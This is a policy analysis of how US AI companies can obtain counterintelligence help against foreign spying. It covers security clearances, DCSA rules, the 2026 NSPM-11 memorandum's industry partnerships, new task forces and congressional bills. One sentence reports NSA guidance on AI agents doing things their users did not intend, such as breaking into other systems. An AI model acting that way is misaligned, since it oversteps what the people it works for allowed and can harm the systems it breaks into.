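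A company with a passive foreign shareholder may need only a board resolution, which is a modest burden. The other measures change how the company runs. Its board must set up a permanent security committee, which meets DCSA at least once a year. The company must also separate its electronic communications from the investor's and may need badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizens away from information they are not authorised to see.

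Some of the restrictions affect ordinary business. One company told MITRE that temporary measures had prevented it from working with its foreign parent to obtain commercial technology, causing a delay of more than a year. Others had to seek DCSA's approval to link their websites to a parent's. Such delays could be very expensive for an AI company that depends on a foreign parent for computing power or engineers.

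Influence can also come from a loan, a contract or a large share of foreign revenue. DCSA may then ask the company to change the loan, find other customers or separate the part of the business that does classified work.

A company funded by venture capital may not know who is behind its investors. Contractors told MITRE that venture firms were reluctant to disclose this, and that some companies asked their investors to speak to DCSA directly. One contractor said that many DCSA representatives lacked the training to assess venture funding. A start-up that raises money every year must also report material changes each time. DCSA took from days to more than a year to process such reports, and its database blocked further updates in the meantime.

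About 3 percent of cleared companies operate under measures to limit foreign control, according to an expert MITRE interviewed. MITRE puts the total at 10,000 cleared companies, so that is about 300. The low share may mean that few defence suppliers have powerful foreign investors, or that companies with such investors don't apply.

### What happens to staff who are not US citizens

Non-citizens, including permanent residents, ordinarily cannot get a clearance. In rare cases, DCSA can grant a "limited access authorization" when a government contract urgently needs a non-citizen's unusual skills and no citizen who has a clearance or could get one is readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, and it covers other classified information only if the government can release it to the person's country of citizenship.

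This exception might let a foreign researcher help with one classified project, but it would be almost useless for counterintelligence. A classified warning about a foreign service would usually contain intelligence information, which the exception does not cover, so the researcher could be barred from hearing that someone was trying to recruit them.

The company can keep non-citizens on its commercial research, but it has to staff classified work without them. If the best person to adapt a model for a classified system is a Canadian, the company must find a citizen to do the classified part, and that citizen can't describe the classified problem to the Canadian. The company couldn't safely solve this by preferring citizens for all its research jobs, because the law limits discrimination by citizenship.

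### How many people a clearance would cover

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees and wins one classified contract. The numbers below are invented, but they reflect the rule against clearing more people than the contract requires.

| Group | Employees | Cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government projects | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Executives and security staff | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Model research | 300 | 10 | 290 |
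| Everyone else | 640 | 0 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 | 955 |

The company has cleared 4.5 percent of its staff and 3.3 percent of its researchers. If its classified work doubled and it cleared twice as many people in each group, 280 of its 300 researchers would still have no clearance. If half the researchers were non-citizens, those 150 ordinarily couldn't get a clearance even if the contract needed every researcher.

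Suppose foreign recruiters approach 30 of the researchers at random. On average, one of the 30 would hold a clearance. The company would have to report that approach to DCSA, but it would not have to report the other 29 unless they suggested possible espionage.

Intelligence recruiters choose their targets deliberately, and a clearance may attract them, as it did the fake consulting firms exposed in June 2026. An AI researcher who adds "Secret clearance" to an online profile could therefore get more approaches, though a cleared company would have to report them.

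### What the company gets for the cost

The contact at DCSA is probably the most useful gain, because the company's security officer can ask that person about a suspicious approach to anyone at the company, cleared or not. DCSA decides whether to help with the uncleared part of the business, though. Classified briefings give a few people at the company a better idea of which foreign intelligence services are active and what they want. Those employees can then tighten access to a project or cancel a trip, even though they can't tell the researchers why.

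The government vets cleared staff using records that no company can buy, and it keeps running automated checks for as long as an employee remains eligible. But the company learns little beyond the outcome. DCSA notifies it when an employee's clearance is granted, denied, suspended or revoked. The security officer may read the employee's background questionnaire only to check that it is complete, and may not share it within the company or use it for another purpose. The company therefore can't use the answers to decide who should have access to its model weights.

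An AI company with a facility clearance can't use the clearance system to screen job applicants. It may request an investigation before someone starts work only if it has made a written offer, the candidate has accepted, and the job requires immediate access to classified information.

But a facility clearance also creates work that has little to do with protecting the company's models. Cleared researchers must report foreign travel, which is a nuisance in a field with colleagues and conferences all over the world. The company must also satisfy officials who may not understand its technology. A space company told MITRE that DCSA had directed it to build two launch pads for the same rocket, one for government payloads and one for commercial ones. The company refused. An AI company might face a similar argument over whether it needs a separate computing cluster.

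A large AI company can handle the work a facility clearance requires, but a start-up may not have enough staff to do the paperwork and develop its product. It can assign the security job part-time to an existing employee, but that employee may be the engineer it needs most for other work.

### Clearing only a few people

A company that mainly wants warnings might prefer to clear only its chief executive, head of research and head of security. The Defense Department can already clear individuals without clearing their company through the DoD Enhanced Security Program, though it built the programme to get commercial technology rather than to protect the companies that make it.

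The Department of Defense's *Enhanced Security Program to Support the DoD Innovation Initiative* (2022) describes how part of the department can sign an agreement with a company that lets named employees receive information up to the Secret level. They may see it only at a government site or a cleared contractor's facility. The department pays for their investigations and manages their clearances, so the company avoids much of the administration.

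The company must still complete the SF 328. The programme doesn't use agreements to limit foreign control, so if officials are too worried about an investor, they can only turn the company away. Companies that hold or are seeking a facility clearance can't take part.

The main obstacle for an AI company is that the agreement must require access to classified information. A general interest in learning about espionage threats would probably not be enough. The sponsoring office can ask DCSA to assess foreign intelligence threats to the company. The instruction requires DCSA to share relevant findings with that office and its military counterintelligence organisation, but it does not require DCSA to tell the company.

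None of the companies that MITRE interviewed had heard of the programme. When they learned about it, they objected that most of the relevant discussions were Top Secret, and MITRE recommended raising the programme's classification limit to that level. The programme remains in effect, however, and the Department of the Air Force (2025) issued its own mandatory instructions for using it in July 2025. A company with technology that the Air Force wants could reasonably ask for an agreement that includes threat briefings related to the joint work.

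### Setting up a cleared subsidiary

Putting the classified contracts in a subsidiary lets the parent's non-citizen staff work much as before, but it does less to solve a problem with foreign investors. DCSA considers the immediate, intermediate and ultimate parents when it assesses foreign control, so a powerful foreign shareholder still counts if its stake is in a parent rather than the subsidiary. The subsidiary may still need an agreement that limits the parent's influence.

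The separation also leaves most of the parent's researchers and executives without a connection to DCSA. A company that wants both the contracts and some protection should have one head of security for both businesses, if DCSA agrees, and tell the parent's staff to report odd approaches to that person.

### Getting temporary sponsorship

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military buy commercial technology, is trying to solve the sponsorship problem. In September 2026, its officials said they would soon invite companies in one field of technology to apply for low-cost prototype contracts. DIU would sponsor the companies it chose and, if DCSA approved them, would hold their clearances for more than a year, according to DefenseScoop. Those companies could then take part in classified conversations about the military's needs before they had won a major contract.

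This would give an AI start-up time to find classified work, with a DCSA contact in the meantime. It would not let DIU sponsor a company just because foreign spies are interested in it. When the period ends, the company would presumably need another classified contract or lose its clearance.

### Which companies should apply

A clearance makes the most sense for a small company that sells mainly to defence or intelligence agencies. If 20 of a start-up's 30 employees are citizens who need classified information for their work, the clearance can cover all 20, probably including most of the people who know the company's secrets.

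A frontier AI company should apply if it wants classified contracts for their own sake. It should treat the counterintelligence support as a useful extra and keep paying for its own security team, because nearly all its researchers will remain outside the clearance system. It should also consider which executives will hold clearances before settling its legal structure, since a clearance confined to a sales subsidiary would do little to protect the laboratory.

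A facility clearance makes sense for a company with a controlling foreign investor only if the company expects a contract large enough to justify possibly years of negotiation and lasting limits on how it works with that investor. Otherwise, the company would do better to spend the money on its own investigators and on getting to know the local FBI office.

An AI company with no government work cannot get a facility clearance, however valuable its models are. It could develop a classified product to qualify, but it would have to build a business around a customer it may not want, and the clearance would still not cover most of its researchers.

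## What the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered and what followed

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered four officials to form partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to protect the companies' technology. The section doesn't require a company to hold a clearance or a government contract, so the partnerships could help AI companies that cannot get a facility clearance or don't want one. As of early December, there appeared to be no public record of a partnership, a list of companies, a vetting service, or a budget or staff for the work.

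Most of the memorandum, NSPM-11, is about getting commercial AI into military and intelligence use quickly. Section 4(c) is three sentences long, and the word "counterintelligence" never appears in the document. President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, had told agencies to give AI developers both counterintelligence and cybersecurity information.

### What section 4(c) requires and what it leaves open

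The four officials are the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director, who is to work through the NSA's AI Security Center. They "shall develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against distillation. The partnerships "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence;
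- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with personnel vetting;
- joint security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and cyber security at data centres;
- technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners".

The officials have to form partnerships, but because of the word "may", they can leave out anything on the list. They could run a red-team exercise with two companies, offer no vetting, and still fairly claim to have obeyed the order. Section 4(c) also doesn't require them to report what they did. Section 5(e), by contrast, requires a strategy on AI security for the government's own systems to be sent to four White House officials for review.

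"Willing" means that a company can refuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also describes the partnerships as voluntary. But the agencies don't have to accept every willing company, and section 4(c) has no entry criteria or application process. The NSA already preferred a few large frontier companies in 2024, so a willing start-up could easily be left out. "Most cutting-edge" is also undefined. A chip designer or data-labelling firm could point out that the memorandum elsewhere includes its kind of product in the "AI technology stack", but section 4(c) doesn't use that term.

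"Technical support" probably means help against hacking, like the free services the NSA offers defence suppliers. Many of those suppliers have no clearance, so treating an AI company like one of them would not give it a DCSA representative or anyone to assess its suspicious contact reports.

Section 4(c) names two of the six services that make up counterintelligence support, threat information and help with vetting. Briefings could count as sharing threat intelligence. The section doesn't mention a named contact, follow-up on reports or investigation, so a company whose engineer gets an odd consulting offer still can't tell from the memorandum whom to call.

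### What help with vetting could mean

The memorandum doesn't explain what "assisting with personnel vetting" involves. It could mean at least three services, which differ greatly in value:

| Possible service | What the company would learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on which checks to make | Little that free government guidance doesn't already cover | None |
| A search of government records for an applicant's name | Whether the government knows of a concern | The answer could expose a source or an investigation |
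| A full background investigation | Whether the person meets the government's standard | Slow and intrusive, and it needs the person's cooperation |

A records search would be most useful to a frontier AI company, which has to judge many applicants quickly. It might catch an applicant who uses a stolen identity or leaves a foreign military employer off their résumé. But if a company suddenly dropped an applicant after a government check, a foreign intelligence service might conclude that the United States knew about that person.

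Section 7(b) requires agencies to carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law", so the limits on background reports and on discrimination by national origin or citizenship still apply. The Privacy Act also bars agencies, with some exceptions, from disclosing records about citizens and permanent residents without their written consent, so an employer would probably need applicants to sign a consent form. An employer that rejected an applicant because of an unexplained government warning might be unable to show a court its reason if the applicant sued.

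DCSA is the obvious agency to do the work because it already investigates people for most of the government. Section 4(c) doesn't name it, but the Defense Secretary could assign it the task because it is part of the department. The harder problem is deciding on what authority DCSA would investigate people who don't need access to classified information, and what it could tell their employer. Capacity would be a lesser obstacle if the work covered only a few companies. DCSA takes on more than 10,000 new investigations a day, so checking each of a company's 3,000 employees once would add less than a third of one day's intake. David Cattler, a former DCSA director, said while in office that he expected "more personnel vetting", according to DVIDS, the military's news service, but he was talking about businesses entering the defence industry.

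### The FBI's missing role

President Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI Director, among other officials, but section 4(c) gives the FBI no task. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) could give a different impression, because it summarizes the memorandum as ordering the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. That phrase comes from section 2(a), which covers all the national security agencies and says these relationships are for making the best models available to government staff. An FBI official could follow section 2(a) fully by buying a company's product, without discussing foreign recruiters.

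The FBI may have been left out because it already had the authority to help companies and didn't need a new order. The last sentence of section 4(c) also directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", which could bring the FBI in. Still, a partnership without the bureau could warn a company about a recruiter but do little to stop the recruiter. A company that tells an NSA contact about a suspicious approach should ask whether the FBI will be told, and call the local FBI field office either way.

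The memorandum may not produce many new warnings either. Section 4(e) makes foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States a priority for intelligence collection, but not foreign intelligence services' operations against American AI companies.

### What happens to a company in dispute with the government

Section 3(b) directs the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to have certain contracts terminated, as far as the law allows. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including their work as subcontractors. The government can terminate a contract for default, when the contractor has failed to perform, or for convenience, when it no longer wants the work.

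Most of section 2 consists of instructions to agencies, so it isn't obvious how a company would breach it. The clearest case involves a rule that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. Crowell & Moring reads section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Anthropic is the company most commentators have in mind. It refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both connect the memorandum's contract terms with this dispute.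 They are fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz was a Defense Department official.

An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if a relationship is necessary for national security, and must report the waiver to two White House officials within 30 days. The examples of possible exceptions include testing arrangements and "threat intelligence sharing". They don't mention help with vetting, though it might fit under "other mission-critical applications".

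On a plain reading, a company could lose its contracts under section 3(b) and still become a partner under section 4(c), because section 3(b) covers contracts and a partnership need not be one. A company that has never sold to these agencies has no contract to lose. But an agency could refuse to partner with a company whose contracts it has just ended, and the company could not use the memorandum to challenge the refusal, because section 7(c) rules out any enforceable right under it.

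The memorandum's exception for threat intelligence doesn't specify which way the intelligence flows. AI developers see foreign hackers misusing their models, and an agency might want a waiver to keep receiving that information without sending any back. The exception also lasts at most a year, and a foreign service may spend longer than that befriending one engineer.

A cleared company could also lose its clearance if the terminated contract was its only classified work. A waiver would help only if it kept some classified work going.

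Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department has not ended all contact. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA, which is part of the department, obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, including to test the defences of American military networks. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of a separate dispute over export controls. These arrangements show that the NSA values Anthropic's model, but not whether anyone at the agency would warn Anthropic that a foreign service had targeted one of its researchers.

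### What agencies have done since June

The nearest thing to a progress report came on 27 August, about five weeks before the deadline. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that there were "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially frontier model companies, but he didn't name any. He was mainly talking about the NSA getting access to their models, and said, "We want access to all the models".

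Some of those conversations concerned a different policy. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of AI models for dangerous hacking abilities. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies had to design the framework by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that takes part may get to know people at the NSA, but the testing doesn't cover the developer's staff or visitors.

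The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also mentions agreements that are separate from the partnerships. In May, the month before the memorandum, eight AI companies agreed to supply the military with AI by putting their products on the Defense Department's classified networks.

On its web page for the renamed AI Security Center, the NSA promises to work with industry using intelligence about threats, but it doesn't name a partner company or describe a vetting service. The October guidance on AI incidents, which the NSA (2026) announced after the deadline, covers cases in which AI agents do things their users didn't intend, such as breaking into other systems. An AI laboratory could use this guidance, but it addresses threats from the laboratory's own software.

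The silence has two plausible explanations. Agencies may have formed partnerships and kept them secret. The NSA declined to name its AI partners in 2024, and companies may not want to advertise that they are targets. The classified annex that the memorandum called for by early September could also contain details of the partnerships. Alternatively, the agencies may have done little. Two of the four organisations were occupied with internal changes, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was laying off staff over the summer and the NSA was preparing to reorganise in October.

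Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the largest companies, since an official can telephone them. It is a weaker explanation for the rest, because a programme meant for start-ups would have to tell them how to join. A White House reply quoted by IANS is another small piece of evidence. The New York Times had reported in December that the administration had shown little interest in technology theft, and an official responded by citing "counterintelligence" actions. IANS quotes no mention of a partnership, though announcing one would have easily answered the criticism. The official may have mentioned one in a part of the reply that IANS left out.

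### The two "Super Intelligence" task forces

The day after the deadline, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists consumers and religious organisations.

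The force has so many groups to consult that it looks more like a forum for AI policy than a security service. Clayton, one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships, could still make it useful to AI companies by giving them a single contact for all the partnerships, but there is no public sign of this yet. Companies might also hesitate to describe their security failures to the force because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, helps lead it. Geller notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that works with companies on defending against hacking, is not part of the effort.

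The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, led by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is the department's main link to Clayton's force. The department's news release, relayed in J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists the task force's targets as foreign state actors, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

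The task force may help an AI company that is the victim of a crime, because prosecutors who understand the technology should be able to build a better case. The department also promises to safeguard critical AI technologies. But the task force focuses on people who misuse AI, whereas the disbanded Disruptive Technology Strike Force dealt with the theft of technology. The new task force can also target companies, so a company that reports a spy could be questioned about its own product. Weiss said that the department had a responsibility to make sure companies "exercise vigorous internal controls" so that their AI behaves as intended.

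| Initiative | Leaders | Main purpose | What a company can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4(c) partnerships, June | Defense and Energy secretaries, Director of National Intelligence, NSA Director | Protect advanced AI | Possibly threat intelligence, vetting and technical support; no public way to apply |
| Voluntary model testing, June | Several agencies; the NSA Director decides which models qualify | Find dangerous hacking abilities | Government testing of its model |
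| Super Intelligence Force, October | Director of National Intelligence and Federal Trade Commission chairman | Coordinate the government's contacts on AI | Possibly a contact; no announced service |
| Super Intelligence Task Force, November | Two senior Justice Department officials | Enforce the law on AI misuse | Possibly a prosecution if it is a victim |

### How outside experts judged the memorandum

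Most outside assessments focus on military AI and contracts and say little about protecting companies from spies. Nguyen's comes closest to covering the subject. He describes shared threat intelligence and security research as incentives, offered alongside large contracts, for companies whose technology the government needs but can't build, with the threat of termination as the penalty. If he is right, protection will depend partly on how useful and cooperative the government finds a company. That would help a frontier developer with bargaining power much more than a small company whose research interests a foreign intelligence service but not the Pentagon.

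Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but also finds that people lack confidence that the administration will follow the memorandum as written. This matters particularly for vetting, because a company would have to hand over its staff's personal details to take part, and it will hesitate if it doubts that agencies will use them only for vetting.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although legal protections also cover non-citizens in the United States. EPIC was writing about the government's use of AI, but the objection applies at least as strongly to vetting, since many AI researchers are foreign citizens and would probably attract the most scrutiny.

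Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the memorandum makes the NSA's center the hub of the government's AI defence. It presents an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic, in which cleared specialists help test and strengthen commercial models, as an example to follow. Extending that arrangement would protect more software, but it would not by itself give companies help with recruiters. The journal's staff also wrote in June that the test would be whether the 90- and 120-day orders produced coherent results. Section 4(c) has no public results to judge.

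### Asking for a partnership

There is no published application process, so a company that wants a partnership has to request it. The NSA's center is the natural place to start because it is the only office named in section 4(c). A short letter should explain what the company makes, why a foreign intelligence service would want it, and what kinds of help the company wants.

If an agency responds, the company should ask some questions before sharing information about its staff, including whether its contact will take reports about people as well as intrusions, which records a vetting check would cover, and what the company may lawfully do with the result. It should also ask whether prosecutors or regulators could see what it discloses, and whether the help would continue through a contract dispute. The agency may refuse to promise anything, but a refusal would still help the company decide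 how much to spend on its own investigators.

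## Proposals for a permanent programme and the choices they face

The next president can revoke NSPM-11 as easily as President Trump replaced President Biden's memorandum, so people who want lasting support for uncleared companies have appealed to Congress. David Feith has made the fullest proposal. The proposal closest to becoming law is a three-year NSA pilot in a Senate bill, but it would admit only companies that already work for the military or the intelligence agencies. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026.

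### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

A company crosses what Feith calls a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough that Chinese intelligence has strong reason to want it. This can happen within months, for example when a prototype starts working, a new material becomes essential to making missiles, or a space start-up becomes central to military communications. Nobody in government has the job of noticing, so officials tend to find out by accident.

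Feith proposes a formal effort, led by the intelligence agencies with the FBI and the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, to identify these companies and study how China tries to get their technology. The government would then offer each company threat intelligence, a designated contact, a voluntary security assessment, help against hackers, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. A company could face "stronger obligations" if it received classified information, sensitive contracts or other access to government.

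Feith's testimony describes a different arrangement for frontier AI companies. They would also get classified intelligence and help with vetting and investigations, but they would have to meet "serious standards" for access to sensitive systems, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. Feith doesn't say whether a law would impose these standards or companies would accept them in return for help, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer with no government work would have any duties.

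The threshold also needs work. It is supposed to solve the problem of officials not knowing that a material exists, but an official can judge that a material is essential to missile production only after learning of it. A dedicated team would find some companies by looking for them, but it would still need a rule for deciding which ones to help.

### What other witnesses and researchers added

Congress scheduled at least six hearings in 2026 on foreign spying, technology theft or the state of American counterintelligence. The hearings produced more agreement about the threat than designs for a programme. On 21 July, the House Intelligence Committee heard Frank Cilluffo, H. R. McMaster and two others as part of a year-long review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to its *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Feith spoke at a separate hearing.

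Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the July hearing that AI makes possible new kinds of analysis for detecting human spying, Defense One reported. If so, a small staff might sort more reports with AI than it could by hand. Some states are building their own counterintelligence capabilities to make up for federal gaps, the subject of a House Intelligence Committee (2026) hearing six days earlier. But Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. A company might one day turn to its state government for help, but probably not soon.

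*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) was given as evidence in April for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) followed six days later, from the head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who is a former member of OpenAI's board. In June, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which studies competition with China's Communist Party, took evidence on economic espionage aimed at states and cities. According to Legis1, the committee must publish recommendations and legislative proposals by 31 December, so more proposals may arrive within weeks.

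In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of NSPM-11, Nguyen urges Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into the defence and intelligence bills. He lists the rules on autonomous weapons, the safeguards on government use of AI, and money for staff, computing power and testing. He does not include the partnerships to protect companies, so Congress could follow his advice and still leave those partnerships to the president.

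### The bills in Congress

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the NSA's AI Security Center 180 days after enactment to start a three-year pilot for sharing intelligence with AI companies. The committee approved the bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, about two weeks before President Trump signed NSPM-11.

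A participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and must already do so for an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so a start-up with no government customers could not join. A participant doesn't need a facility clearance, though the NSA may consider whether it has cleared staff or is willing to get more. The definition also requires each participant to be a "United States citizen", which Congress would probably need to fix because the programme is aimed at companies.

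The NSA could brief companies separately or together. It would have to write procedures for removing secrets from its warnings, for example with "tear lines", which separate the part of a report that officials can share more widely from the rest. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity and could not pass it to anyone outside the pilot without permission. A developer that learned of a threat to its data supplier would therefore have to ask the NSA before warning the supplier.

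The pilot covers hacking much better than recruitment. The bill's definition of threat information includes compromised networks, distillation, sabotage and fraudulent access to a company's systems, which would probably cover a job applicant with a false identity. A recruiter who approaches an engineer in person fits only a catch-all category for clandestine activity directed at an AI system, its supply chain or "other necessary components", a phrase that an NSA lawyer might not read as including engineers.

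The Senate Intelligence Committee took a broader approach in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), filed in August. Members wrote that they had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about counterintelligence. They directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI's counterintelligence division to write and carry out a joint strategy for threat intelligence, defensive briefings and two-way exchanges. The strategy would cover model developers, infrastructure providers and academic and non-profit researchers, whether or not they have a government contract.

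This direction is more promising than the pilot for an uncleared start-up worried about a recruiter. It is also weaker, because a committee report is not law and this part of it sets no deadline. However, agencies usually follow such directions to stay on good terms with the committee that oversees them. The committee also favoured faster clearances or "one-time read-ins" for AI companies and researchers. A read-in lets someone hear a particular secret without completing the full clearance process, so an uncleared head of research could receive a classified warning.

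Another part of the bill would help companies without creating a new programme. It would add businesses domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to the "foreign instrumentalities" covered by the economic espionage law. Prosecutors could then convict someone who stole a secret to benefit a Chinese company without proving that the Chinese government was involved, the point on which the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed. The change could not revive those charges, because Congress can't criminalise past conduct. It would also label as "espionage" thefts that involved no intelligence service.

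The House has its own intelligence bill, H.R. 9624 (wtfvote.us, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee approved it in July. According to the committee's summary (2026), the bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand its role and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats. It would also make the FBI account for its spending on counterintelligence and counterterrorism. Congress could then see whether counterintelligence money was being spent on something else.

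The committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, has sought a larger change. His SECURE Act would have set up a new counterintelligence center under the Director of National Intelligence, with staff and powers that the existing one lacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Follow Rick Crawford’s plan to fix counterintelligence*. The plan became part of the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Congress passed a final intelligence act in December 2025 as part of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but that version seems to omit the new center, since both committees' plans for 2027 still refer to the old one. "We aren't done," Crawford said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025).

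Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defence authorisation act, as CyberScoop notes, but this year's defence bill has struggled to pass. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier over the war in Iran. Business groups were still lobbying both armed services committees in October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

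| Proposal | Help for an uncleared AI company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feith's graduated partnership | Threat intelligence, a contact and assessments once its technology becomes important | Testimony only |
| Senate pilot at the NSA | Intelligence, if it already serves the military or an intelligence agency | Approved in committee; not known to have passed |
| Joint FBI and counterintelligence center strategy | Threat intelligence, briefings and two-way exchanges | A committee direction, not law |
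| House intelligence bill | More sharing about AI threats | Approved in committee; not known to have passed |
| SECURE Act | Nothing specific; a stronger coordinating body | Apparently left out of the 2025 act |
| Writing NSPM-11 into law | Depends on which parts Congress chooses | A think-tank recommendation |

### Who should qualify

Congress could let officials choose the companies, set a measurable threshold, or let companies volunteer. The table applies each method to four invented companies, with the threshold set at $100 million a year in AI development spending.

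| Company | Officials' list | Spending threshold | Self-nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developer | Included | Included | Included if it applies |
| Twelve-person start-up with a better training method | Included only if an official has heard of it | Left out | Included if its founders see the danger |
| Data supplier whose staff work in a developer's offices | Probably left out | Left out | Included if it applies, perhaps at its customer's urging |
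| Large company that spends heavily on routine AI products | Probably left out | Included | Included if it applies |

A list lets officials use the best evidence of need, which is intelligence about what foreign services are trying to get. But if it leaked, those services would learn which companies the government considers most valuable. Officials could also leave out a company they dislike. The Senate pilot would forbid the NSA to exclude a company for its political views, but a company that lost all its military and intelligence contracts in a dispute would no longer meet the entry test, so it would stop receiving the warnings.

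A spending or technical threshold is predictable, and outsiders can check whether officials have applied it fairly. But size is a poor guide to importance. A threshold based on computing power would also go out of date as developers learned to train models with less of it, and would mostly admit rich companies that can already afford their own investigators.

Letting companies nominate themselves makes use of what founders know about their technology long before the government does. The Defense Department's cyber programme for suppliers has attracted far fewer members than the department expected, which suggests that a flood of weak applications is unlikely. Companies that don't realise anyone would want to spy on them are the most likely to stay away, so officials would still need to invite some.

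Any of these methods could favour large companies. The Senate bill addresses this by forbidding the NSA to choose participants in a way that gives any of them a competitive advantage. But it also lets the NSA consider a company's security maturity and its supply of cleared staff, both of which cost money. Supporters of those criteria can reasonably reply that a careless company might leak a classified warning and expose the source behind it.

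Two levels of support would answer most of this objection. Any American company that could explain in a page what it makes and why a foreign intelligence service would want it could get a contact, unclassified briefings and answers to its reports. Classified warnings would go only to companies that officials invited and that could keep the warnings secure. Large companies would still get more attention, but partly because foreign intelligence services approach them more often.

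### Who should provide it

DCSA has the most relevant experience, because it already assigns a contact to thousands of companies and sorts the reports they send. It could check whether a consulting firm that wrote to an AI company had also written to defence contractors. Adding 500 companies to its 12,500 cleared facilities would increase the total by only 4 percent, but DCSA is already far behind on its reviews, and the new companies would be among the more demanding. Congress would also need to give it a clear role outside classified contracts.

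The FBI can already help any company and investigate what companies tell it, but its leaders can move counterintelligence agents to other work, as field offices have been doing. Congress could pay for posts reserved for working with companies and require the FBI to report each year how many it had filled. That would make it harder to reassign these agents quietly, though it would not produce experienced agents.

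The NSA is a good choice for countering hacking and distillation because it collects the relevant intelligence and already talks to frontier developers. The FBI is better suited to handling a recruiter in San Francisco.

A new office could concentrate on companies from the start. The Senate bill would create a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, which deals with many chip and AI companies through export controls. It is unclear from the committee's one-sentence summary whether the office would advise companies or mainly protect the department. Companies might hesitate to confide in a department that can penalise them for breaking export rules. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who voted against the bill, called the office a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence agencies.

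Any new body would also have to find staff. Charles Faddis, a former CIA officer, liked the aims of the SECURE Act but asked, "Who is going to do it?" He thought the FBI did not know how to run counterintelligence operations and the CIA had become less effective. The House Intelligence Committee published his comment alongside praise for the act in its collection of reactions, *What They Are Saying* (2025).

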